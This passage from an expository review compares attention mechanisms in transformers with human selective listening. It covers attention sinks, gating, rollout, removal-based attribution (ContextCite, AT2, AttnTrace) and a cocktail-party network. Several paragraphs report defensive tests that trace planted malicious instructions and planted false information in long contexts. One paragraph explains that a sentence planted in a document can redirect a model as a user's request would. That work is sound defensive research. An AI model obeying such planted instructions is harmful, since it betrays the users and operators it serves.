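Large models now use a related method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in both open models learns its own number to add to the softmax denominator, so a head can give no weight to any token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention that goes to this learned term and does not scale the other weights back up. The weights on real tokens can therefore sum to less than 1. In principle this makes an attention map easier to read, since a sum of 0.05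 over all the tokens would show that the head was nearly idle.

The first token is still a sink in some layers of these models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports the pattern mainly in the middle layers. Its strength rises and falls from one layer to the next, probably because alternate layers attend only to nearby tokens and so can't reach the start of the text. The paper suggests that the first token keeps its role because the learned term has no value vector, so a head can use the term to add nothing but not to add a constant. This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with the finding that shrinking the sink's value vector does harm. A learned term without a value vector also couldn't cancel other tokens' contributions.

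Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) left softmax as it was and added a gate, as they describe in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. After a head has computed its weighted sum, the gate multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position. A head with nothing useful to add can then have its output reduced to almost zero, whatever its weights are. They compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token:

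| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| After the sum, one number per vector entry | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| After the sum, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the value vectors, before the sum | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| After the sum, same numbers for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |

The sink almost disappeared when the gate came after the sum and depended on the attending position. A gate on the value vectors can't be as selective, because it depends on the token that supplies the information and must be the same for every position that uses that token. The gates also improved the models' predictions, so these models did not need sinks to work well. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that sinks are necessary, but a model may still need some way to limit how much its heads add.

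Qiu and colleagues measured predictions, training stability and performance on long texts, but did not test whether the weights had become better explanations, and there is reason to doubt that they had. In a model with sinks, a large weight on the first token is a sign that a head is idle. In a gated model, an idle head may spread its weights over ordinary words in a pattern that looks meaningful, while the gate multiplies the result by, say, 0.02. Someone who looks only at the weights would then credit words that contributed almost nothing. To interpret the weights correctly, they would need to consider both the gate and the value vectors.

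The most direct evidence that removing sinks helps interpretation comes from much smaller models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their parameters to be zero, which leaves few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with everything else held at its average value. Some of their models had a learned sink term in each head. They found that this term led to "cleaner attention circuits" and made little difference to how well the models predicted text. This is a judgement about how easily researchers can trace a computation through a very unusual network, and it doesn't show that the weights would rank words more accurately in an ordinary one.

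One of their circuits also shows why attention weights should be examined together with value vectors. The circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. A head in an early layer gives nearly the same weight to every token so far, so its attention map shows no pattern, but its value vectors are large only for opening brackets. The head therefore computes the proportion of opening brackets in the text, which the model uses as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.

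A head in a later layer compares this measure with its learned sink term. If the list is nested, the head's score exceeds the sink's, and the head makes the model more likely to output two closing brackets. Otherwise, nearly all the weight goes to the sink and the head adds almost nothing. The weight on this sink therefore shows whether the head treated the list as nested.

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets make up 0.2 of 10 tokens but only 0.1 of 20 tokens, the same proportion as one bracket among 10. The full model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The extra list items added nothing to the early head's sum and changed the answer only by taking weight away from the brackets.

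## Tracing an answer through many layers

In Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, the later head uses a measure that an earlier head has already computed from all the tokens so far, so the later head's weights cannot show which of those tokens were brackets. Taking value vectors into account gives a correct account of what a single layer took from each position. But by a late layer each position holds a mixture of many words, so this account does not show what the layer took from each word.

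Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly this mixing becomes a problem. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". In a removal test, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and compared the effects with the attention weights at the position the classifier reads. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third.

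### Two tokens and two layers

Suppose a decoder with two layers and one head per layer processes two tokens, and every value vector passes on its position's information unchanged. Token 1 can attend only to itself. In layer 1, token 2 puts a weight of 0.9 on token 1 and 0.1 on itself. In layer 2, it puts 0.1 on token 1 and 0.9 on itself. Someone who looks only at layer 2 would conclude that token 1 supplied 10 per cent of token 2's output.

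But after layer 1, nine-tenths of what the second position holds came from token 1. Most of the weight that this position puts on itself in layer 2 is therefore really weight on token 1. Adding the two routes gives

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91

so token 1's share is 91 per cent. This calculation ignores what the position already held in the residual stream. Suppose that half of each position's new content comes from the head and half is what was there before. Token 2's weight on token 1 then falls to 0.45 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 2, and the share becomes

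0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775

or about 48 per cent. If the old content makes up nine-tenths instead of half, the share falls to 10 per cent, the same as the last layer's figure but only by coincidence. The attention weights are identical in all these cases. They don't show how much of the stream each layer replaces, and the answer depends heavily on it.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's method, attention rollout, is the half-and-half calculation. They average the weights of all heads in a layer, mix the resulting matrix W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own content, and multiply the layers together:

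A = ½W + ½I

They also proposed a variant called attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A route through several layers can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the two-token example, token 1 can send 0.05 by one route and 0.45 by the other, a total of 0.50. The method calculates each token's maximum separately, so the maximums can add up to more than 1.

| Rank correlation with removal effects | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
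|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout clearly improves on raw weights in the late layers. However, its best figure is barely above the 0.69 that raw weights reach in the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, so for this small model the first layer's raw weights would have worked almost as well without the extra calculation. On a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, rollout from the last layer had a correlation of only 0.13 with gradients, compared with 0.09 for raw weights.

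Rollout also ignores the value vectors, which is a serious fault in a decoder with attention sinks. If every position puts 70 per cent of its attention on the first token in each of 32 layers, rollout halves that to 35 per cent, so each layer leaves 65 per cent of the remaining share with other tokens. After 32 layers, the other tokens together have about a millionth of the total, even though the sink added almost nothing at any step. Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would favour early tokens in decoders without a correction.

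*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative decoder. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 in picking out the relevant text, compared with 73.7 for the AtMan method, which alters attention and observes how the output changes. Rollout also ignores the output probabilities, so it can't show why a model gave one answer instead of another, which is what people usually want to know.

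Rollout is now mostly of historical interest for language models. A later method, ALTI, also combines layers but, according to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), accounts for the residual connections and the rescaling of vectors within each block. People still use rollout elsewhere. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number, but treats the result as an approximation rather than a record of how the model's vectors changed.

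### Removing random sets of passages

A removal test avoids all these assumptions about routes, because it measures the effect on the output however the information travelled. It takes a lot of computation, but *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply it to long documents with a small number of runs.

In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite makes 32 copies of the text and deletes each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half. For every copy, it calculates how likely the model would have been to give its original answer. It then fits a linear model:

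log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here vᵢ is 1 if the copy contains sentence i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that sentence's score. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a straight line fitted to probabilities could give values above 1 or below 0.

Normally 32 results are too few to determine 98 scores. ContextCite therefore favors solutions in which most scores are zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, as the Antarctic example depended mainly on two. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so a much longer document needs few extra copies. Random sampling keeps the number of trials small, as it did in Sperling's partial reports.

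Removing sentences in random sets also helps when two of them carry the same information. In the review that calls a film both dull and tedious, removing one word at a time gave both words a score of zero. With random removal, the verdict is certain whenever "dull" is present and stays the same half the time when "dull" is missing, because "tedious" remains in half of those copies. If the scores are fitted to probabilities for simplicity, each word gets 0.5.

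Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 copies, it consistently matched or beat gradients, average attention and leaving out one sentence at a time. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi, even though the two models have the same general design. ContextCite also ranked a hidden malicious instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95 per cent of cases.

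Explaining each answer still takes 32 more runs of the model. These can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used the attention weights to predict the results of those runs. They began by observing that heads differ greatly in how informative they are. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and listed the lengths of a player's three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 attended to those three numbers. Two heads in other layers attended to parts of the report that seemed unrelated, and the average over all heads was highest on a token that looked arbitrary.

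Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head a coefficient for how far to rely on it. The score of a passage is

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ

where aₕ is the weight that head h puts on the passage while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples and removed random sets of tokens from each 32 times. They then adjusted the coefficients until the predicted effects of the removals correlated with the real ones as closely as possible. Instead of deleting the tokens from the text, they blocked all attention to them in every head and layer.

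The coefficients then stay fixed, and explaining a new answer only requires a weighted sum of numbers the model computes anyway. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and question answering. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, tracing the final answer back to the reasoning that preceded it.

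Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by how far the probability of the answer fell when the five highest-ranked passages were removed, and by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of new random removals. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with a substantial number of removals, even on Phi, where average attention was again poor. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

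Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 therefore saves time for anyone who has more than about 2,000 answers to explain.

This is the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about which inputs mattered, but extracting it took removal tests. The heads with large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi and spread more evenly in Llama, so nobody could have picked them out with a general rule. Sun and colleagues' experiment with conflicting passages had a similar result: attention weights did best or nearly worst depending on the head.

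AT2 also uses only the weights that lead directly from the answer to a passage, although its training data include indirect effects. Its success means that the direct weights of certain heads correlate with a passage's total effect, even if the information reached the answer indirectly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two other limits. The method adds up the effects of separate passages, so it cannot represent passages that matter only together. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of all the candidate words, not just the one the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to words that support both.

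### From text to images

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that reason in writing about an image. They divided each image into regions, such as objects and blocks of text, and learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. Training took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. The table gives the lowest and highest average rank correlations between predicted and actual removal effects among four models.

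| Method | Correlation | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.02 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.69–0.71 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.70–0.72 | 0.02–0.03 |

Even random scores reach 0.3, probably because removing more regions does more damage whichever ones they are, so any set of positive scores will predict some of the damage. Average attention does only slightly better than random scores, while the learned coefficients match a method about a hundred times slower.

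The coefficients transferred less well between tasks than they had for text. On one of the models, coefficients trained and tested on the same kind of task gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.74. When Kang and colleagues trained them on one kind, such as mathematics, and tested them on another, such as documents, the correlation fell to between 0.53 and 0.65. Training on a mixture of tasks restored the correlation.

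When the model's reasoning was going wrong, the predictions also became less accurate, starting about a fifth of the way through. This may be because Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients only on examples that the model answered correctly. The lower accuracy matters because people most want to know what a model relied on when its answer is wrong.

### When several passages push the same way

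An attacker who wants to manipulate a model often plants the same message several times. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used attention weights to look for such passages and found that simply averaging the weights across a passage's tokens is misleading for two reasons. A few tokens, such as full stops, receive most of the attention within a passage, and the small weights on the rest are mainly noise that dilutes the average. And when several passages push the model toward the same output, attention is divided among them, so each receives less.

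A softmax calculation shows how strong this sharing can be. Suppose one token has a score of 4 and 50 ordinary tokens have scores of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the token gets a weight of 54.6 / 104.6, or 0.52. If the text contains five such tokens, each gets only 0.17. Wang and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the largest weight, which is 1/m for m tokens with identical keys.

Sharing attention among the five planted tokens cannot change the ranking within a head, because the ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between their scores. Each of the five still has 54.6 times the weight of an ordinary token. But averaging over heads can change the ranking. Suppose another head always puts 0.3 on an irrelevant word and nothing on the planted tokens. With one planted token, the average over the two heads is about 0.26 for that token and 0.15 for the irrelevant word. With five,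 each planted token averages 0.08, so the irrelevant word ranks first.

AttnTrace keeps the average over heads but changes the other steps. It uses only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage, and it repeats the calculation 30 times, each time with a random 40 per cent of the passages, so that fewer planted passages compete for attention at once. Wang and colleagues tested it against other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using six datasets. In three, they planted a malicious instruction five times in a long text, and in the other three, they planted five passages of false information for each question. Each method selected the five passages it scored as most responsible for the model's output, and the table shows what fraction of these were planted.

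| Dataset | Average attention | AT2 | One passage removed at a time | ContextCite | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (instruction) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA (instruction) | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| QMSum (instruction) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions (false facts) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA (false facts) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
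| MS MARCO (false facts) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

AT2 did better than the plain average when the planted text was an instruction and worse when it was false information. Wang and colleagues suggest the important heads differ from task to task. This fits the weaker transfer Kang and colleagues found with images, and suggests the robustness Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported for AT2 may be less general.

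These scores count a planted passage as correct whether or not that copy had any influence, so they do not quite measure which passages the model used. Removing one passage at a time scored very badly, but if four other copies are enough to produce the false answer, then the output did not in fact depend on the fifth.

AttnTrace can also trace the output of models whose attention weights are private, by running the text and the output through Llama-3.1-8B instead. It recovered 92 per cent of the planted instructions when GPT-5 had written the answers, almost the same as the 93 per cent for Llama's own answers. This is useful for investigating an attack, but Llama's attention weights cannot show what GPT-5 attended to. The method finds text that would influence a language model, and in these cases the same text had influenced GPT-5.

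### Answers that depend on earlier sentences

Information gets mixed in the text a model writes as well as in its layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads when someone was born and replies, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the birth year to the document, but it may find no source for the age. When ContextCite deletes parts of the document, the model's first sentence stays in place, and the model could calculate the age from that.

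The gap grows when a model works through many steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a test on 685 multi-turn conversations, annotated to show which earlier turns each statement ultimately came from, sometimes through as many as 17 steps. Methods that processed the whole conversation in one pass found 11 to 38 per cent of the sources. Tokengeist applies such a method repeatedly, first to the statement, then to the turns it came from, and so on backwards. This raised the figure to between 82 and 94 per cent across four models. FlashTrace, described in *Tracing the Evidence*, works similarly but traces sources back through generated tokens for a limited number of steps.

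### Why a head attends where it does

None of these methods explains why a head gave a passage a high weight. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for this in 2025. A head computes the score for a pair of positions from the vectors at those positions. If each vector is a sum of features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties, the score splits into a sum with one term for every pair of features.

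For example, at the end of "The capital of France is", a head might attend to "France" with a score of 6. The breakdown might assign 5 of the 6 to the pairing of a feature for "a fact about a country comes next" at the current position with a feature for "name of a country" at the earlier position. The remaining 1 would come from many small terms. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of how a model reaches an answer took the attention weights as given, so they could show what a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

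The method explains attention scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Part of each score also remains unexplained, because the features never reproduce a vector exactly. The method accounts for what a head selected, but a removal test is needed to determine whether the output depended on it.

### What removal tests miss

Redundant inputs can still hide each other's effects when the removals are random. Suppose a text contains m copies of a fact, any one of which is enough for the answer. A copy then makes a difference only if all the others are missing, which has a probability of ½ to the power m − 1. For two copies this gives the score of 0.5 found above, but for five it gives 0.06, less than an equal share of 0.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail in such cases, and suggest testing its predictions on a few removals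 not used to fit it. A score of 0.06 is still higher than the zero for an irrelevant passage, which may be why ContextCite found most of the planted passages in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The second copy of a fact can also be in the model's memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage on how to use a function in a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer.

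To test this under controlled conditions, they gave three models questions about computer security, each with six relevant passages. They then trained the models further on the source documents of three of the six passages, and compared how four methods ranked the passages before and after this training. Identical rankings would score 1 on their measure of agreement, and the rankings before and after training scored between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings would score about 0.33, so some of the later rankings matched the earlier ones barely better than chance.

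Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should count even if the model already knows its contents. That standard is too strict if the aim is to find out what the output depended on, because the models may have relied less on the passages after the extra training. The study's results do show that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could have answered without it. When the researchers used the scores to tell passages the models had been trained on from new ones, every method did about as well as guessing.

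They also point out that researchers usually judge these methods by further removals. One test measures the drop in probability when the top passage is removed, which is almost what the leave-one-out method measures. Another measures correlation with the effects of random removals, which is close to what ContextCite optimises. As expected, ContextCite came first or joint first on that test for every model and dataset tried. AT2 has the same advantage, since its coefficients come from removals much like those in its tests.

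Another problem is that deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, and then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. "He" refers to Charlie, but without the sentence about Charlie it refers to John. The score for the deleted sentence includes the effect of that change.

Blocking attention to a passage, as is done when AT2 is trained, keeps every other word in its place. But the model was probably never trained on text with such a gap, so part of the effect may come from the gap itself. Deletion and blocking also both remove about half of the text at a time, which leaves the input further from normal than removing a single sentence would. Agreement between the two methods would be better evidence than either result alone, because they have different side effects.

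### Layers without attention weights

Some recent hybrid models have fewer attention weights to read. Many of their layers keep a running summary of fixed size and update it at each token, instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one. This saves memory and time on long texts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses ordinary attention in only one of every four layers.

A researcher can often use the update rule to calculate how much each earlier token contributes to such a summary. These contributions can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are not shares in the way softmax attention weights are. A heat map of the remaining attention layers would omit whatever the model carried in its summaries, as well as what bypasses attention through the residual stream. AT2 could still learn coefficients for the remaining attention heads, but there would be fewer of them.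 ContextCite would work unchanged, because it needs only the text and the probability of the answer.

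## A network trained to listen at a cocktail party

In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a neural network to do the task Cherry gave his listeners, which was to follow one voice among several. They could compare the network's answers with people's and also examine how it reached them. Nobody could look inside Cherry's listeners this way, and the transformers that researchers can examine do not have to do this task.

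The researchers who trained the network were testing an idea that came from recordings of single neurons. *Solving the cocktail party problem with a design inspired by the brain* (Hess, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment on monkeys by Stefan Treue and Julio Martínez Trujillo. Each neuron responded most to a particular visual feature. It became more active when the monkey attended to that feature and less active when the monkey attended to something else. Attention seemed to multiply the neuron's response by some factor, which neuroscientists call a gain. It was unclear whether such gains could explain both people's ability to follow a voice in a crowd and their failures to do so.

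### From a sample of a voice to a set of gains

On each trial, the network first receives two seconds of the target voice alone, as a cue to the voice and its location. It then receives a mixture in which the same person says something different from the same place while other people talk or other sounds play. It has to identify which of 800 words the target is saying halfway through the mixture. If the target says "only tomorrow can" while another voice says "you better believe", the correct answer is "tomorrow".

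A fixed simulation of the inner ear splits the sound at each ear into 40 frequency bands. A stack of trained layers then detects more and more complex features. When the cue passes through, the network averages each feature's activity over the two seconds, at every stage. The average, m, measures how strongly the target voice has that feature, and the network converts it into a gain:

gain = a + (1 − a) / (1 + e^(−b(m − c)))

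Here a is the lowest possible gain, c is the activity at which the gain is halfway between a and 1, and b determines how steeply the gain rises. Each stage has its own a, b and c, which training adjusts. When the mixture passes through the same layers, the network multiplies every feature by its gain throughout the mixture.

Suppose a is 0.1, b is 4 and c is 1, and the cue is a man with a deep voice. A low-pitch feature that averaged 2 during the cue gets a gain of 0.98, and a high-pitch feature that averaged 0 gets 0.12. If the man's voice in the mixture then raises the low-pitch feature to 10 and a woman's voice raises the high-pitch feature to 10, the network passes on 9.8 for the man and 1.2 for the woman.

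These gains range from a to 1, so the network mostly turns down features that the target lacks. Each stage then begins by subtracting the average activity of all features and dividing by their spread. This normalisation makes the target's features stand out more.

### Training without human answers

Griffith and colleagues trained the network on nearly four million mixtures, each with one to six competing sounds in a simulated room. In half the mixtures, the competing sounds came from the same place as the target, so that the network could not rely on location alone. Training rewarded only the correct word and adjusted the gain settings and feature detectors together.

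The researchers used no human answers in training, so any resemblance to people had to come from the task, the sounds and the network's design. But the design was not entirely independent of human data, because the researchers took their candidate layouts from earlier networks for hearing, and such networks had already matched people closely on other tasks. They trained ten layouts and averaged the results.

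### The same mistakes as people

For the first comparison, 195 people did the task online with headphones. Both ears received the same sound, so listeners could not use location to tell the talkers apart. The listeners and the network both recognised more of the target's words when the competing talker was of the opposite sex, and when that talker spoke Mandarin instead of English.

People rarely reported a word that the wrong talker had said, but they did so more often when the target was quieter than the other voice or when both talkers were of the same sex. The network made these mistakes in the same conditions and almost as often.

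The network does not get tired or bored but makes similar errors, so Griffith and colleagues argue that some of these human errors are inevitable when two voices share features. A gain that passes one deep voice will also pass another. The network analyses both voices together and still confuses them, so such errors do not require a limited channel like Broadbent's. People confused the voices slightly more often than the network did, perhaps because of lapses of attention.

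Another experiment, with 90 people, removed pitch by turning the recordings into whispers. When only one person spoke, people recognised whispered words about as well as normally spoken ones. With a second talker, whispering made the task much harder for both people and the network. Pitch therefore seems to matter mainly for selecting the voice and less for recognising the word.

### Predictions about location

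Voices are easier to separate when they come from different directions. To check that the network used direction, Griffith and colleagues simulated an earlier experiment that placed competing voices at equal angles on either side of the target. Neither ear then hears the target more clearly, so relying on the better ear would not help. The network still benefited from the separation about as much as the 18 people in the original experiment did.

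They also simulated an illusion. People struggle to follow the target when the same loudspeaker also plays a competing voice. The target becomes easier to follow if a second loudspeaker plays another copy of the competing voice, starting 4 milliseconds earlier. People then hear that voice as coming from the second loudspeaker and treat the later copy as an echo. The network also did better with the second copy, although it added more of the sound the network had to ignore.

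Griffith and colleagues then ran the network on every combination of target and competing locations, which would have taken far too long with people. They noticed two patterns and tested both on new listeners in a room with a curved wall of loudspeakers.

Moving the competing voice sideways helped the network much more than moving it up or down by the same angle. Thirty-three people showed the same difference with separations of up to 60 degrees. A likely reason is that the brain works out horizontal direction mostly from differences between the sounds reaching the two ears, whereas vertical direction depends on subtler cues that a second voice can obscure. The network needed only a small sideways separation when the target was straight ahead, but a much larger one when the target was at 90 degrees to one side. Another 28 people showed the same pattern.

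These two results are the strongest evidence for the model, because Griffith and colleagues could not have designed it to fit data they had not yet collected. The network matched the pattern of people's results but not their overall level of performance. People began both experiments at about the network's level and then improved, perhaps because they got used to the room, while the network's settings stayed fixed.

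### Early or late selection?

To find where selection takes effect in the network, Griffith and colleagues ran three recordings through it with the same gains: the target voice alone, the competing voice alone, and the mixture of the two. At each stage, they measured how closely the activity for the mixture correlated with the activity for each voice. The two correlations were similar in the early stages. The correlation with the target was clearly higher only in the later stages, and this held for all ten layouts. Networks with random settings did not show this pattern.

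Recordings from people's brains also show that the attended voice stands out mainly in later areas of the auditory cortex. Griffith and colleagues call this late selection, but they mean late in a series of processing stages, whereas Deutsch and Deutsch meant after the analysis of meaning. The network identifies single words and doesn't need to understand sentences, so it cannot test Deutsch and Deutsch's claim. Selection and information about words both became stronger towards the end of the network, so the result does not show that the network identified both talkers' words and then selected one talker's.

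The researchers also trained four alternative networks and compared all five with people across 200 experimental conditions. The second column shows the share of the variation in people's scores that each network's scores accounted for. The third shows the typical difference between the network's scores and people's, in percentage points.

| Network | Variation explained | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
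| Gains at every stage | 96% | 7 |
| Gains on the ear simulation only | 92% | 13 |
| Gains after normalisation instead of before | 87% | 17 |
| No gains, cue supplied as extra input | 86% | 16 |
| Gains at the last convolutional stage only | 45% | 22 |

A network with gains only on the ear simulation did fairly well. These gains are 80 numbers, one for each frequency band in each ear, and they act before the network has recognised anything, much as Broadbent's filter does. The network with gains only at the last stage did worst, and it did no better when the voices were separated in space, probably because later stages retain less information about location.

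The correlations could easily mislead someone about the cause of selection. The target's advantage appears in them only at late stages, but gains applied only at late stages do not produce human-like listening. Small early changes may build up over several stages before they show in the correlations. Comparing the alternative networks can't prove this, however, because each was trained from scratch and could have learned different features. Switching off the gains at one stage of the finished network would be a more direct test.

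### Gains beside attention weights

Both mechanisms multiply internal numbers to give some information more influence, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Feature gain | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| What it multiplies | One feature, throughout the mixture | One token's whole value vector |
| What determines it | The cue | The match between the current query and every available key |
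| How often it changes | Once per cue | At every position, in every head and layer |
| Fixed total | None | 1 for each head and position |
| Way round it | None | The residual stream |

Gains select kinds of information, so if the target and a competing talker share a feature, the gain on that feature applies equally to both. An attention head can give different weights to two tokens that share most of their features, but it cannot pass on only part of a value vector by changing the token's weight.

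Gains also do not compete directly. All of a voice's strong features can have gains near 1, whereas only one token can have a softmax weight that high. The normalisation step brings back some competition by measuring each feature against the rest. That step seems to matter, since the model matched people less closely when the gains came after it.

This network has a single target, like a listener following one voice. But a transformer layer has several heads that can give high weight to different tokens at once, so it usually has no single target.

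The gains resemble Treisman's attenuation more closely than attention weights do, because they weaken an ignored voice for as long as the target stays the same. But the network has nothing like the low threshold that Treisman proposed for a listener's own name. Only the cue sets the gains, so nothing the ignored voice says can change them.

### Capacity, goals and intention

Zhao and colleagues identify three broader differences between human attention and transformers, the first of which is capacity. People can miss striking events while busy with something else. In a 1999 experiment, half the participants counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Zhao and colleagues argue that transformers have no comparable limit and, with enough computing power, can process an entire input in parallel, whatever its size.

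A transformer does lack a single channel like Broadbent's, since it has many heads and a residual stream. But "whatever its size" is too strong, because a model accepts only a finite context, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the memory needed for keys and values grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The fixed sum of the weights is another constraint. The token with a score of 4 that got 52 per cent of a head's attention among 50 ordinary tokens would get only 1 per cent among 5,000. To keep its 52 per cent, it would need a score of about 8.6. Training can produce larger gaps between scores, so the fixed sum makes it harder for a head to focus on one token among many but does not prevent it.

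*Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) looks for such an effect in small transformers, using a memory test called N-back, in which each answer depends on the item N steps earlier. Most of the larger models scored above 95 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly as N increased. The paper links the decline to attention spreading over irrelevant positions. Large language models can do much worse for other reasons. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which large language models failed an N-back task that a two-layer transformer can solve, so the failure can't be due to a general limit of the transformer design.

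The second difference concerns goals. People's attention responds both to striking events and to what they are trying to do. A transformer's attention weights depend on the text in front of the model, including any instruction in it. A question about dates changes the queries at later positions and can shift their attention towards dates, much as telling a listener to follow the left ear changes what the listener selects. Zhao and colleagues describe attention in transformers as entirely driven by data, on the grounds that training determines the weights, but training fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys, not the attention weights themselves.

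*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this kind of control. It compares where people looked in images with the attention of two decoders, a transformer and an older recurrent network. The transformer's attention changed more from task to task than the recurrent network's, as people's did, but the recurrent network's attention was closer to where people looked. The decoders also differed in size, so their designs may not fully explain these results.

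The network still differs from a transformer in where the control comes from. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), ordinary self-attention has no separate circuit that can withhold or release information, because the same operation both ranks the tokens and retrieves their contents. An instruction is just more text, so a sentence planted in a document can redirect a model in the same way as the user's request, which makes the attacks studied with AttnTrace possible. In Griffith and colleagues' network, a competing talker who said "listen to me instead" would not change the gains.

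The third difference is intention. Zhao and colleagues stress that people decide what to attend to, persist with it, and read other people's intentions from the direction of their gaze. They say that transformers have no inherent cognitive states of this kind. We can't tell from attention weights whether they are right, and it would make no difference to which tokens an output depended on.

The experimenter chooses the listening network's target, so the network also leaves out how people choose what to attend to. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) observes that neuroscientists, too, usually study the effects of attention signals separately from how the brain generates them. Hess notes that the model does not fully capture people's ability to listen to "the person on my left" without first hearing a sample of that person's voice. It also can't try harder when the task becomes difficult.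 Its success suggests that we don't need intention to explain how selection works once there is a target, but it doesn't explain how people choose one.

### Do the gains explain the network's answers?

The experiments give good evidence about what the network relies on, because they changed the input and measured the effect on the answers. Removing pitch or placing the voices together made selection worse, and an illusory change of location made it better, so the network must use both the sound of the voice and its apparent direction. The experiments work like removal tests, but they alter properties of the sound instead of removing whole words.

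The design also ensures that the cue can affect the processing of the mixture only through the gains. If a different cue makes the network report the other talker's word, the gains as a whole must be responsible, which is a guarantee that attention weights don't provide. This conclusion doesn't depend on the network's resemblance to people.

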